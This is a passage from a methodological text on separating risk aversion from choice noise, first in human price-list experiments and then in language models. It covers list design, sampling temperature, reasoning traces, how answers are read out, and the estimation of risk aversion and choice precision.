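In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) used two such lists to question the finding, reported in several earlier experiments, that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. If these people also make more random choices, the lists themselves could have produced that result. The 2013 working paper of the same title gives the details.

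Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danes aged 18 to 80 to take part online for money. About 11% responded, and 2,334 people completed the first experiment in 2008. A year later, 1,396 of them completed the second. In the test of cognitive ability, subjects had ten minutes for 20 tasks, each of which involved completing a matrix of symbols.

Both lists had ten rows, and in each row subjects chose between two gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. On the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns in every row. The riskier one paid 5 or a larger amount that rose from 60 in the top row to 220 in the bottom. A risk-neutral subject takes the safer gamble in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight. On the second list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 2 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. A risk-neutral subject takes the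 safer gamble in five rows of this list. (The 2013 paper prints 5 instead of 2 for the riskier gamble's low payoff, but 2 fits its description of the list better.)

Estimating one r for everyone gave 0.25. An error-free subject with that r would take the safer gamble three times on the first list and seven times on the second. With a tremble of probability e, the expected numbers of safer choices become 3 + 2e and 7 − 2e. More errors therefore look like more risk aversion on the first list and less on the second.

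The results followed this pattern. The correlation between cognitive ability and the number of safer choices was −0.073 on the first list (1,756 subjects) and +0.114 on the second (1,142 subjects). Among the 905 people who took both lists and switched at least once on each, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. The effects are small, with one standard deviation more ability going with about 0.14 fewer safer choices on the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more on the second. But preferences do not easily explain the change of sign, since the people and their test scores were the same.

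The levels support the same conclusion. At the average test score of 8.8, the simple regressions predict 4.4 safer choices on the first list and 5.5 on the second, which are much closer together than 3 and 7. Differences in r between people could account for some of this. However, Andersson and colleagues also found that the gap between a person's two counts grew with cognitive ability, as expected if abler subjects make fewer errors.

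They then estimated r and the noise together, using CRRA utility and contextual noise. When they assumed the same noise for everyone, each additional correct answer on the test lowered r by 0.008, which was significant only at the 10% level. When they let noise vary between people, the effect on r shrank to 0.004, no larger than its standard error. Each correct answer also lowered the noise parameter by 0.009, or about 4% of its average size, and this estimate was nine times its standard error.

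More agreeable subjects, as measured by a personality questionnaire, were more risk averse, and this relation was the same whether or not noise could vary. Unequal noise can hide a difference in preference as well as create one. Age became significant only after the correction, because the greater noise in older subjects' choices had hidden that they were slightly less risk averse.

In a follow-up paper, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) repeated the estimation with random preferences and a tremble. The table gives the change in r for each additional correct answer, with standard errors in brackets.

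| Data used | Same noise for everyone | Noise varies between people |
|---|---|---|
| First list only | −0.0148 (0.0046) | −0.0130 (0.0042) |
| Second list only | +0.0011 (0.0033) | +0.0016 (0.0035) |
| Both lists | −0.0088 (0.0047) | −0.0065 (0.0043) |

Letting noise vary hardly helped when only the first list was available. Most of its rows favour the riskier gamble, so additional safer choices could come from either trembles or risk aversion, and a more flexible model cannot separate them. Pooling the lists helped more. With both remedies, the relation was no longer significant, and each correct answer lowered the chance of a tremble by about 1.8 percentage points.

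The 95% interval for the final figure, about −0.015 to +0.002, includes both zero and the estimate with equal noise, so these estimates don't show that ability and risk aversion are unrelated. The opposite correlations are stronger evidence, because they show that either list alone would have misled a researcher, and in opposite directions. Comparing reasoning conditions on a single list could mislead in the same way, with reasoning in place of cognitive ability.

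### Where to place the sure amounts

To centre a list on the certainty equivalent, the experimenter needs an estimate of it, and it may differ between reasoning conditions. A short pilot in each condition, with widely spaced amounts, gives a rough estimate. The main list should then run from well below the lowest pilot estimate to well above the highest.

A wide range of sure amounts is enough to remove most of the bias from additive noise. With sure amounts from 0 to 20, cutting σ from 2 to zero changes the safe share by about 0.1 percentage points, because the model rarely errs at either end of the range. A wide range doesn't protect against trembles, which are as common at the ends as in the middle. A 20% tremble would lower the safe share on this list from 59.5% to 57.6%.

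A sure amount equal to c gives the most information about c but none about the noise scale σ, because the model picks each option half the time whatever σ is. With logistic noise, the most informative amounts for σ are about 2.4σ from c, where the model picks the worse option 8% of the time. For c = 8 and σ = 2, these amounts are about 3 and 13. If reasoning cuts σ to 0.5, they become 6.8 and 9.2. A list used both with and without reasoning therefore needs small steps near c and larger steps further out. With uneven steps, the raw share of safe choices means little, so the analyst has to fit the whole curve.

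If the steps are too large for a very consistent model, the data give only an upper limit on σ. Suppose the model always chooses the gamble over a sure 7 and always chooses a sure 9 over the gamble, in 50 replies each. Its error rate is then below about 3% with 95% confidence. If c is 8, σ is below about 0.29, but it could be a tenth of that.

The list should also include several sure amounts between c and the expected value. A model that reasons may start choosing whichever option has the higher expected value, which would move its switching point from 8 to 10. Only sure amounts between 8 and 10 can distinguish that rule from the model's earlier preference. If every sure amount were below 8, the model would choose the gamble every time under either one.

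### Varying probabilities and stakes

Gambles with only 50% chances, like the Danish ones, are easy to understand, but they cannot show whether a chooser distorts probabilities. Adding small and large chances solves this only if each gamble has its own list of sure amounts. At r = 0.24, the certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of 20 tokens is about 1, and that of a 90% chance is about 17.4. If the experimenter offered sure amounts from 2 to 10 against both, every error with the 10% gamble would be a choice of the gamble, and every error with the 90% gamble would be a choice of the sure amount. A noisy chooser would therefore seem to like gambles that rarely pay and dislike gambles that almost always pay. Economists usually attribute this pattern to probability weighting, but here it would come from random errors and the range of sure amounts offered.

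When the prize rises from 20 to 200, the sure amounts should also rise tenfold, so that both lists cover the same part of the choice curve. Even then, the noise σ may not grow in proportion to the payoffs. In effort-based models of human error, people take more care when more is at stake.

### Error checks, order and familiar numbers

Including dominated options lets an experimenter measure errors without assuming anything about risk attitude. In the top row of the second Danish list, for example, the riskier gamble pays 2 or 40 on the two sides of a coin and the safer one pays 25 or 45, so the safer one is better whichever side comes up. An experiment needs some checks in which the sure amount is dominated and some in which the gamble is. If only sure amounts were dominated, a model that always took the gamble would pass every check. For a gamble on 20 or 5, a sure 4 works for the first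 kind of check and a sure 21 for the second.

A tremble picks the better option half the time, so the chance of a tremble is twice the error rate on these checks. Zero errors in 50 replies implies an error rate below about 6% and a tremble rate below about 12%. This result is only weak evidence about additive noise, which may be large near indifference and still cause almost no errors when one option is much better. The checks should not be included in any count of safer choices, since choosing the sure 21 doesn't show risk aversion.

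Lists also need to show the options in both orders and with the labels swapped. If the sure amount always comes first and position bias adds 0.8 to its log odds, the choice curve crosses 50% at c − 0.8σ instead of at the certainty equivalent c. For c = 8, the crossing is at 6.4 tokens when the noise scale σ is 2 and at 7.6 when it is 0.5, so a cut in noise would look like a fall in risk aversion even on a perfectly balanced list.

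Asking about each amount in a fresh conversation is also safer than showing the whole list. Andersson and colleagues review several experiments whose results fit a habit among people of switching near the middle of a list, although noise alone could produce the same pattern. A language model that sees all the rows could follow that habit or keep its answers in line with one another, which would make it look more consistent than it is.

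A language model may have learned the usual human answers to a famous experiment along with its amounts, a problem that rarely arises with human subjects. Charles Holt and Susan Laury popularized the price-list format in 2002, and many later papers print their amounts. Reasoning may make a model more likely to recognize the source. The experimenter can reduce this risk by changing the numbers. Multiplying every payoff by 1.37 turns the prize of 20 into 27.4 and, if CRRA utility holds, should move the certainty equivalent from 8 to about 11. If the famous version, run separately, gives a very different r from the rescaled one, the model is probably recalling answers, since such a small change in stakes should have little effect on r.

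### Keeping beliefs out of the measurement

All of these rules assume that the model and the experimenter agree about the probabilities. When the prompt states that a random draw pays 20 with probability 50%, they have little room to disagree, and the experimenter can check by asking the model for the probability in a separate conversation. But in a realistic scenario, such as an investment in a new company, the model has to estimate the chance of success itself, and reasoning may change its estimate.

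Suppose reasoning lowers the model's estimate of its chance of winning 20 from 50% to 40%, while r stays at 0.24. The certainty equivalent falls from 8 to 6.0. An analyst who still assumed 50% would calculate an r of 0.43 and report a large rise in risk aversion. The analyst could not detect the mistake with any choice of sure amounts, because the whole choice curve has moved.

One response is to measure the belief as well. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, testing six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks. The tasks were steering a drone through unseen wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and dividing money among three assets of different volatility. In each trial the chooser rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers classified the decision on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

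They then fitted an ordered logistic curve for each chooser and task. With x as the danger rating divided by 100 and Y as the decision category, the model is

ln[P(Y ≤ k)/P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1 to 4

The four values θₖ set the boundaries between neighbouring categories. The slope β measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. It is negative when greater danger leads to more caution. To measure bias, Sun and colleagues averaged the expected category over all danger ratings from 0 to 1. A lower average means the chooser acts more cautiously at the same perceived danger.

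Five of the six models kept the same order of bias in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most aggressive of all six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Dropping it after seeing the results overstates the agreement. Even so, if the orders were random, the chance that at least one group of five models would keep the same order across all three tasks is below one in 2,000. The order of sensitivity was not stable across tasks.

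Separating belief from decision is useful, but sensitivity and bias do not correspond exactly to noise and preference. The ordered logistic model fixes the size of its random shocks, so halving a chooser's noise doubles its β and θₖ. Noise also changes the bias score. Suppose a chooser becomes one category more cautious each time perceived danger passes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Without noise, its bias score is 2.0. Adding logistic noise with a scale of 0.2 to the perceived danger raises the score to about 2.2, nearer the middle of the scale, although the boundaries have not moved. With skewed lists, noise shifts the safe share in the same way.

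A better measure of preference is θₖ/β, the danger rating at which the chooser is equally likely to pick a category above or below boundary k. It corresponds to the certainty equivalent, and 1/|β| corresponds to the noise scale. Noise might explain part of Grok 4's reversal, since noise moves a model's average choice towards the middle of the scale, and the model could then rank above the others in one task and below them in another. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at similar danger ratings in the investment task, Grok 4 chose its most common category 97% of the time.

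Two models may use the danger scale differently, so that one rates a situation 60 and the other rates it 80, and this difference would appear as a difference in bias. Ratings also varied under identical conditions. In the drone task, the standard deviation of Qwen3 Max's ratings was then about half their mean. Such random variation in x usually flattens the fitted slope and makes a chooser look less sensitive than it is. The model in that task also gave its rating only after the flight, when it had reviewed its own moves and collisions, so a reckless flight could have raised the perceived danger. Finally, r cannot be calculated from the ratings because they are not probabilities.

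Asking a model to rate the danger before deciding complicates a study of reasoning, because the rating is already a small step of reasoning. In the investment task, models had to identify trends, rate the risk and then divide the money in one reply. A model that answers immediately can instead give its rating in a separate conversation. This keeps the decision immediate, but the analyst learns only the average belief for each scenario, not the belief behind each choice. Gambles with stated probabilities avoid this trade-off, so they should supply the main estimates of r and σ. Realistic scenarios can then be used to test whether the result carries over.

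## Setting the reasoning conditions and locating the randomness

After choosing the gambles, the experimenter has to decide whether the model will answer immediately or reason first. An immediate one-letter answer involves a single random draw, while a reasoning trace involves many, so the same choice share can come from very different processes.

### An immediate answer is a random utility model

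The proof by Buchanan and Foster that token sampling is a random utility model is short. Suppose token i has the logit uᵢ and the temperature is T. Add a random shock to each logit:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Tεᵢ

The shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Picking the token with the highest total U then selects each token with the same probability as the softmax rule.

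To see why, fix εᵢ, the shock of token i. Token i beats token j if εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that token i beats every other token is the product of its probabilities of beating each one. Averaging that product over εᵢ, with the substitution y = e^(−εᵢ), gives the integral of e^(−Ky) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Here K is the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T) over every token j in the vocabulary, including i, so 1/K is the softmax probability of token i.

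The difference between two Gumbel shocks follows a symmetric logistic distribution, even though each shock is skewed. Changing the temperature therefore can't move a choice share across 50% when the model gives a one-letter answer to a fixed prompt.

Temperature is noise that the experimenter sets, but it is only part of the noise scale. Buchanan and Foster write the logit as κV plus a constant, where V is the value of the option and κ is the model's own scale, meaning how far one unit of value moves the logit. The log odds of A over B are then

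(κ/T)(V_A − V_B)

and the noise scale σ, in units of value, is T/κ. Sampled choices reveal only the ratio κ/T. A choice precision of 2 could come from κ = 2 at a temperature of 1, or from κ = 1 at a temperature of 0.5. If a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a difference in precision between two conditions may reflect nothing more than the provider's settings. Setting the same temperature for two models doesn't give them the same noise either, since κ ranged from 0.039 to 1.482 across the seven open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

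The equivalence also requires sampling from the whole vocabulary. Many services apply a setting called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. If A has a probability of 97% and top-p is 0.95, the model never answers B and looks perfectly consistent. Setting top-p to 1 prevents this. As a check, the experimenter can repeat some questions at another temperature. The certainty equivalent should stay the same, and σ should change in proportion to T.

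### What a reasoning trace changes

When the model reasons first, the probability of an answer a is an average over every trace t that it might write:

P(a) = Σ p(t) · P(a | t)

Here p(t) is the probability of the trace, and P(a | t) is the probability of the answer given that trace. Temperature affects both, and lowering it can move the gamble's share of answers across 50% even though the logits stay the same. This cannot happen when the model answers immediately. Suppose a trace can open in three ways. The most likely opening has a probability of 40% and leads to the sure amount, while the other two have 30% each and lead to the gamble. At a temperature of 1, the gamble's share is 60%. A lower temperature favours the most likely opening, so the share falls to 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25, and at zero the model never takes the gamble.

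A trace may also largely determine the answer before the last token is sampled. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that take both images and text reasoned and answered several times in a row, with all their earlier text still in context. After the first round, the probability of the answer tokens rose to nearly 1, although the answers were no more accurate. The paper argues that a single trace has the same effect to a lesser degree if it builds towards a conclusion. The mechanism should be similar for choices between gambles, even though they have no correct answer.

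Suppose that half of a model's traces compute expected values and then take the gamble 99% of the time. The other half follow a rule of caution and take the sure amount 99% of the time. The gamble's overall share is 50%, exactly as if the model were indifferent and every trace ended in a coin flip. What differs is where the variance lies. If the gamble counts as 1 and the sure amount as 0, and Pₜ is the probability of the gamble after trace t, then

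P(1 − P) = average of Pₜ(1 − Pₜ) + variance of Pₜ

0.25 = 0.0099 + 0.2401

Only 4% of the variance arises after the reasoning trace is complete, but a curve fitted to the choice shares would treat all of the variance as noise.

The same mistake can occur with a ladder of sure amounts. Suppose the gamble pays 20 or nothing with equal chances. The model switches to the sure amount at 10 when its reasoning trace computes expected values, and at 6 when the trace is cautious. For sure amounts from 1 to 15, the best-fitting logistic curve has a certainty equivalent of 8 and a σ of about 1.3, but the model doesn't value the gamble at 8 in any reply. The process is closer to a random preference model, except that a whole decision rule is drawn for each reply instead of a value of r.

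### Splitting the variance

To measure how much of the variation lies between traces, the experimenter samples many traces for one prompt and looks at the answers each leads to. This is easy with open weights, because one more pass through the model after a finished trace gives the logits of the two letters, from which Pₜ can be calculated. If a service lets users supply a trace for the model to continue, two answers from each trace are enough. In the example, two answers after the same trace differ 2% of the time, and two answers after different traces differ 50% of the time. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives the 4% again.

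Using the variance of the traces' observed shares instead would exaggerate the differences between traces. If every trace ended in a coin flip and the experimenter drew two answers from each, each observed share would be 0%, 50% or 100%. The variance of these shares would be 0.125, even though every trace had the same 50% chance of producing either answer.

The split also depends on the sure amount. When the sure amount is 4, both rules in the example favour the gamble, so the total variance is only 0.0099 and none of it lies between traces. Most of the sampling should go to amounts where the overall share of gamble choices is well away from 0% and 100%.

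Cutting a trace short and sampling new continuations shows when the model settles on a choice. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) did this with sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions with known answers. It counts a trace as committed once one answer's probability stays above a threshold, such as 80%, until the end. About 64% of the variance in the point of commitment lay within a single model and question set, though part of this came from differences between the questions. The method requires many samples. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 continuations per sentence, or 4,000 for a 40-sentence trace.

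Comparisons between continuations and fresh traces also need equal total token budgets, since a continuation benefits from the tokens already spent. Under this condition, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that a partial trace was worth more than a new start in only 1 of 178 cases.

To test whether a cautious sentence in the middle of a trace changes the choice, an experimenter can resample from just before that point and compare the continuations that express caution with those that don't. This is a better test than writing the sentence in by hand. In decision tasks, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that such handwritten edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

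Differences between prompts are another source of variation in choices. In the matching game that Foster used, Gemma 4 with reasoning on chose the same action in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompt versions whose payoffs did not leave it indifferent. Pooling the versions can hide this consistency, just as averaging over the two listing orders can. An experimenter who sampled only one reply per version would mistake an effect of wording for randomness.

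In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) removed sampling by having their models always generate the most likely token, so each prompt had a single trace. They calculated choice shares across prompts that differed in payoffs, option order and wording. A steep fitted curve in that design shows that choices are consistent across prompts, but not whether other traces for the same prompt would lead to the same choice.

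### Labelling the decision rule

When traces lead to different choices, researchers often have another language model read and label them to find out what distinguishes them. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) used such coders to record whether each written rationale calculated expected values, and the coders agreed almost completely. OpenAI's o3 often made the calculation, even in military scenarios, whereas GPT-4o rarely did so in any scenario. But both options in each problem had the same expected value, so the calculation could not have decided the choice, and labeling it does not identify the decision rule the model used.

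Labels can also be too broad to explain why traces differ, because they apply to nearly all of them. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled traces in which a model predicted people's choices between gambles, and found expected value in 6,495 problems and heuristics in 51. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a finer scheme, with 15 strategies in four groups, for games in which players contribute to a common pot.

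For gambles, a short list of deciding factors is probably enough. In a trace, the model might choose the higher expected value, give up some expected value for certainty, or compare only the worst outcomes. It might also base its choice on a guess about what the question is testing. In one trace that Tak and colleagues print, about a choice between $20 and $30, most of the reasoning is about whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "Indifferent".

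The coder should not see the final choice, or the label may just restate it. The experimenter can then split the variance between traces into variance between rules and variance among traces that share a rule. In the example, all 0.2401 of the variance between traces is between the two rules. If traces with the same label still lead to different choices in real data, the list of rules is missing something that affects the choice.

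### Ways of turning reasoning on

No reasoning setting changes only the reasoning. The table shows what each type of comparison holds fixed and what may change with it.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on or off in one model | Weights | Instructions, answer format, available temperatures |
| Effort levels in one model | Weights and prompt | Output length, undisclosed provider settings |
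| Prompted reasoning or an immediate answer | Weights and sampling settings | Wording that may suggest a decision rule |
| A reasoning model and a conversational model | Gambles and prompts | Weights, and so the preferences themselves |

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is the best starting point, but other settings can change along with reasoning. Foster ran three open-weight models in both conditions. He tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 with reasoning off but used only 1 with reasoning on, so only the replies at temperature 1 can be compared fairly. Even at that temperature, his instructions about how to answer differed between the two conditions.

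With open weights, researchers can make a tighter comparison by keeping the prompt and the final request the same and changing only the number of reasoning tokens. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* with six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models chose among five or seven auction bids, each with a stated chance of winning. Every question had a right answer, the bid that maximized the chance of winning times the profit from winning. The researchers forced each reasoning trace to a fixed length between 0 and 768 tokens and took the most likely option letter as the model's answer.

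On one of the study's two markets, most models did worse than random choice when they did not reason. Models trained to reason may answer strangely when they can't. An immediate answer from such a model is still a valid measurement of the no-reasoning condition, but it may not reveal a settled preference that reasoning then changes.

A forced limit is also different from a low level of effort. Khaleti and colleagues measured how much reasoning closed the gap between a model's score without reasoning and an exact calculator's score. On bids based on eBay prices, reasoning limited to 256 tokens helped little, and one model did slightly worse than with no reasoning. At 768 tokens, the six models closed 42% to 85% of the gap. Five of them were also tested with the freedom to stop when ready, within a limit of 4,096 tokens, and closed 91% to 100%. The shorter limit often ended a trace before the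 model had evaluated every option. In a risk experiment, a trace that stops halfway through calculating a gamble's expected value could lead to an erratic choice unrelated to risk attitude. The limit should be high enough that very few traces reach it, and the experimenter should report how many do.

Setting an effort level avoids cutting the reasoning off abruptly, but the provider decides what each level means. Varying the level also compares more reasoning with less. If a service doesn't let users switch reasoning off, the lowest level has to serve as the baseline, and the results don't show how the model chooses when it answers immediately.

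Prompted reasoning lets the experimenter control the instructions, which is useful only if the instructions don't determine the answer. Some prompts in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tell the model to compute the expected value before it states how much it would pay for a gamble. A change in willingness to pay after such a prompt shows the effect of that instruction, but is little evidence of how the model reasons without it. A neutral request to think step by step is safer.

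Comparisons between a reasoning model and a conversational model are the hardest to interpret, because different training may have given the two models different risk attitudes before either generates any text. These comparisons can show whether a pattern is widespread, but not what caused it.

Commercial services add changes that the experimenter cannot see. Foster could set the temperature to 1 only where the service accepted a temperature setting, and the providers returned summaries of the reasoning and did not disclose all their sampling settings. Without the full reasoning trace, an experimenter cannot resample answers from it, so σ can only describe the total variability of the choices. Changing the hardware and software can also change the answers, even when the most likely token is chosen at every step. When Khaleti and colleagues tested this, 94% of one model's answers stayed the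 same, compared with 99% to 100% for the other models.

### Reading the answer out of a trace

The same reasoning trace can lead to different answers depending on how the experimenter asks for the answer letter. Reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token. Khaleti and colleagues first requested the letter right after the last reasoning token, without the end marker. They then added the marker to the same traces and requested the letter again.

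The difference was largest for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft. With the block open, the model closed 42% of the gap on the eBay bids and 24% on bids from a simulated advertising market. Closing the block raised these shares to 84% and 81%. The model's letter matched the choice stated in its trace 57% of the time with the block open and 95% of the time with it closed. On the eBay bids, four of the other models gained 5 to 14 percentage points, and one gained nothing.

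A faulty readout like this could easily be mistaken for low choice precision. Suppose 90% of a model's traces end in favour of the gamble, but the readout replaces the conclusion with a coin flip 40% of the time. The gamble's share falls to 74%, and the log odds drop from 2.20 to 1.05. An analyst would estimate the model's precision at less than half its true value.

Errors from the readout also hid Phi-4-mini-reasoning's tendency to bid too high. With the block open, 22% of the model's wrong answers were the highest bid on the menu, close to the 17% expected if it had picked wrong options at random. After the block was closed, the share was 42%, so many of the earlier errors had probably come from the readout.

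Even when a model closes its reasoning block, the letter it gives may not follow from the trace. The models still passed over bids that their own calculations ranked first. Tak and colleagues print a trace in which a model that they had not steered towards any emotion chooses between $20 and $30. At the end of the trace, the model decides to respond "Indifferent", but the answer printed after it is B, the $30.

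The experimenter should therefore let the model decide when to stop reasoning, only then take the letter, and separately record the choice stated in the trace. Replies where the letter and the stated choice differ should stay in the data. Dropping them would remove errors only from the reasoning condition, since the immediate condition has no trace to check, and would make reasoning seem to reduce noise more than it does.

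## Estimating risk aversion and choice precision together

The data are counts of how many replies chose each option in each pair, under each reasoning condition. The analyst has to estimate two numbers per condition from these counts, one for the attitude to risk and one for the noise. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task is a good place to start, because they estimated both numbers from logit scores in some models and from answers alone in others.

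### The portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster offered models two investment portfolios at a time, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and asked for the letter of the preferred one. They gave each portfolio the value

V = μ − βR

Here μ is the expected return in percent. R is the raw second moment (the average squared return), which equals the squared standard deviation plus μ². A positive β means risk aversion.

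Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Their values of R are 125 and 1,000. Compared with the safer portfolio, the riskier one gains 5 points of return and loses 875β, so the chooser prefers it if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057.

Because β enters V linearly, raising β always lowers the value of the portfolio with the larger R relative to the other. The utility behind this formula, x − βx² for a return of x, also has a constant second derivative, so the reversals that Sung and Wincelberg proved for CRRA need not occur. But at β = 0.011, this utility peaks at a return of about 45%, and a return of 60% has lower utility than one of 40%.

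### From logit scores to β and κ

With open weights, one pass through the model gives the logits of the letters A and B. Buchanan and Foster regressed the gap between them, A minus B, on the differences between the two portfolios:

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + error

The scale κ is how far one unit of value moves the logit, so θ₁ should equal κ and θ₂ should equal −κβ. This gives

κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂/θ₁

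The position term α is the extra logit that option A gets for being listed first. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two gaps. If the gap is 1.5 in one order and −0.5 after the portfolios swap places, half the difference is 1.0, the part due to the portfolios, and half the sum is 0.5, the part due to position.

The study used 680 pairs of portfolios and excluded any pair in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. An algorithm picked pairs in which the differences in return (Δμ) and risk (ΔR) varied widely and independently. If the two differences had always risen together, the regression could not have separated a liking for return from a dislike of risk.

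A given prompt always produces the same logits, so this regression has no sampling error. Its residuals show where the formula for V fails to describe the model, and its standard errors reflect that misfit.

### When only the answers are visible

Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the logits. The analyst then has to ask the same question many times and fit the choice probability

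p = Λ(α + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR), with γ₁ = κ/T and γ₂ = −κβ/T

where T is the temperature. If Y of the n valid replies to a pair choose A, that pair adds

Y ln p + (n − Y) ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. The best estimates of α, γ₁ and γ₂ are the values that make the total over all pairs as large as possible. Then β = −γ₂/γ₁, and κ = Tγ₁ if the temperature is known. Buchanan and Foster asked about 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. That comes to 16,000 requests per model.

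Since β is a ratio of two estimates, its standard error has to reflect the uncertainty in both. The delta method does this by treating the ratio as a straight line near the estimates:

Var(β) ≈ [β² Var(γ₁) + 2β Cov(γ₁, γ₂) + Var(γ₂)] / γ₁²

Dividing by γ₁² makes the result unstable when γ₁ is close to zero. If γ₁ is only one or two standard errors from zero, the model has barely responded to expected return, and neither β nor its standard error is reliable.

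The information in each reply is proportional to p(1 − p), so one reply at indifference provides about as much information as 25 replies to a pair where the model picks the same portfolio 99% of the time. However, as on the ladder, choices exactly at indifference carry no information about the noise, and so none about κ. Buchanan and Foster therefore suggest a broad first wave of pairs, followed by a second wave near the estimated line of indifference that still varies return and risk separately. They did not run the second wave, because they wanted to give every model the same pairs.

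### Twelve models that answer at once

All twelve models answered with one letter and no reasoning. The noise scale in the table is 1/κ, measured in percentage points of expected return.

| Model | β | κ | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.311 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.632 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 1.0 |
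| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.162 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.249 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.039 | 26 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.098 | 10 |

Every model was risk averse, with estimates of β ranging from 0.0031 for the smaller Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. In the example pair, the riskier portfolio has the higher estimated value for the first eight models in the table, and the safer one does for the last four. The smaller Qwen 3 should choose the riskier portfolio in about 67% of its replies, and Ministral 3 in about 38%.

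Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama 3.1 have nearly the same β, but Llama's noise scale is more than six times as large. An analyst who saw only choice shares on a few pairs could easily mistake Llama's near-random answers for indifference between risk and safety.

The standard errors of β are small, at most 0.0004 among the open models, but they don't account for changes in wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same pairs in a compact layout, the smaller Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutrality. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under each of two other wordings, which would put it in the middle of the table. So part of the nearly fourfold spread in β may come from how each model responds to one prompt.

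The choice of pairs affected κ more than β. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the selected pairs with random ones, β changed by 12% or less in each of the seven open models, but κ rose in all of them, by between 7% and 47%. The selected pairs tended to differ more in value, so the rise in κ could occur because logit gaps grow less than proportionally when differences in value are large. An analyst should compare precision only between estimates made on the same pairs.

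Buchanan and Foster also tested their estimator on a preference they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama so that its logit gaps would match κ(Δμ − βΔR) for a chosen β, then estimated β on pairs the model had not seen in training. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456, with standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017. The estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets, so both targets fall outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper reports that they fall inside. The errors are too small to matter for any investment decision, and they may come from the training rather than the estimator.

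A less prominent result of the same exercise is more useful for separating noise from preference. Three copies trained with the same target β but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4 had estimated κ values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The method can therefore detect a change in precision that was deliberately trained into a model.

### Estimating the certainty equivalent directly

The same approach works for a ladder of sure amounts. A logistic regression on the sure amount s models the log odds of taking it as a + bs, so c = −a/b and σ = 1/b. The analyst can also write the log odds as (s − c)/σ and estimate c and σ directly.

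Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that these two forms are the same model, though researchers sometimes treat them as rivals. His examples come from transport, where the ratio of interest is how much travellers would pay to save time, but the argument applies equally to c. Both forms reach the same maximum likelihood and the same estimates, and the delta method gives exactly the same standard errors as direct estimation. If two programs give different estimates of c on the same data, one of them has probably failed to converge or has fitted a different model.

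The log-likelihood in a and b has a single peak, which makes that form easier to fit. A search in the direct form can miss the best fit if it starts from a bad point, so it is safest to run the ordinary regression first and convert its results into starting values for c and σ. For confidence intervals, Hess favours the likelihood-ratio method, which keeps every value of c that fits almost as well as the best one. These intervals are the same in either form and can be asymmetric if the data are lopsided.

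### Why the intercept misleads

Suppose a model goes through the ladder twice, first without reasoning and then with it. The regressions give log odds of −4 + 0.5s without reasoning and −16 + 2s with it. The value of c is the same in both conditions, since 4/0.5 = 16/2 = 8, and only the noise scale changed, from 2 to 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the intercept, which dropped by 12, might wrongly report that reasoning made the model far less willing to take a sure amount.

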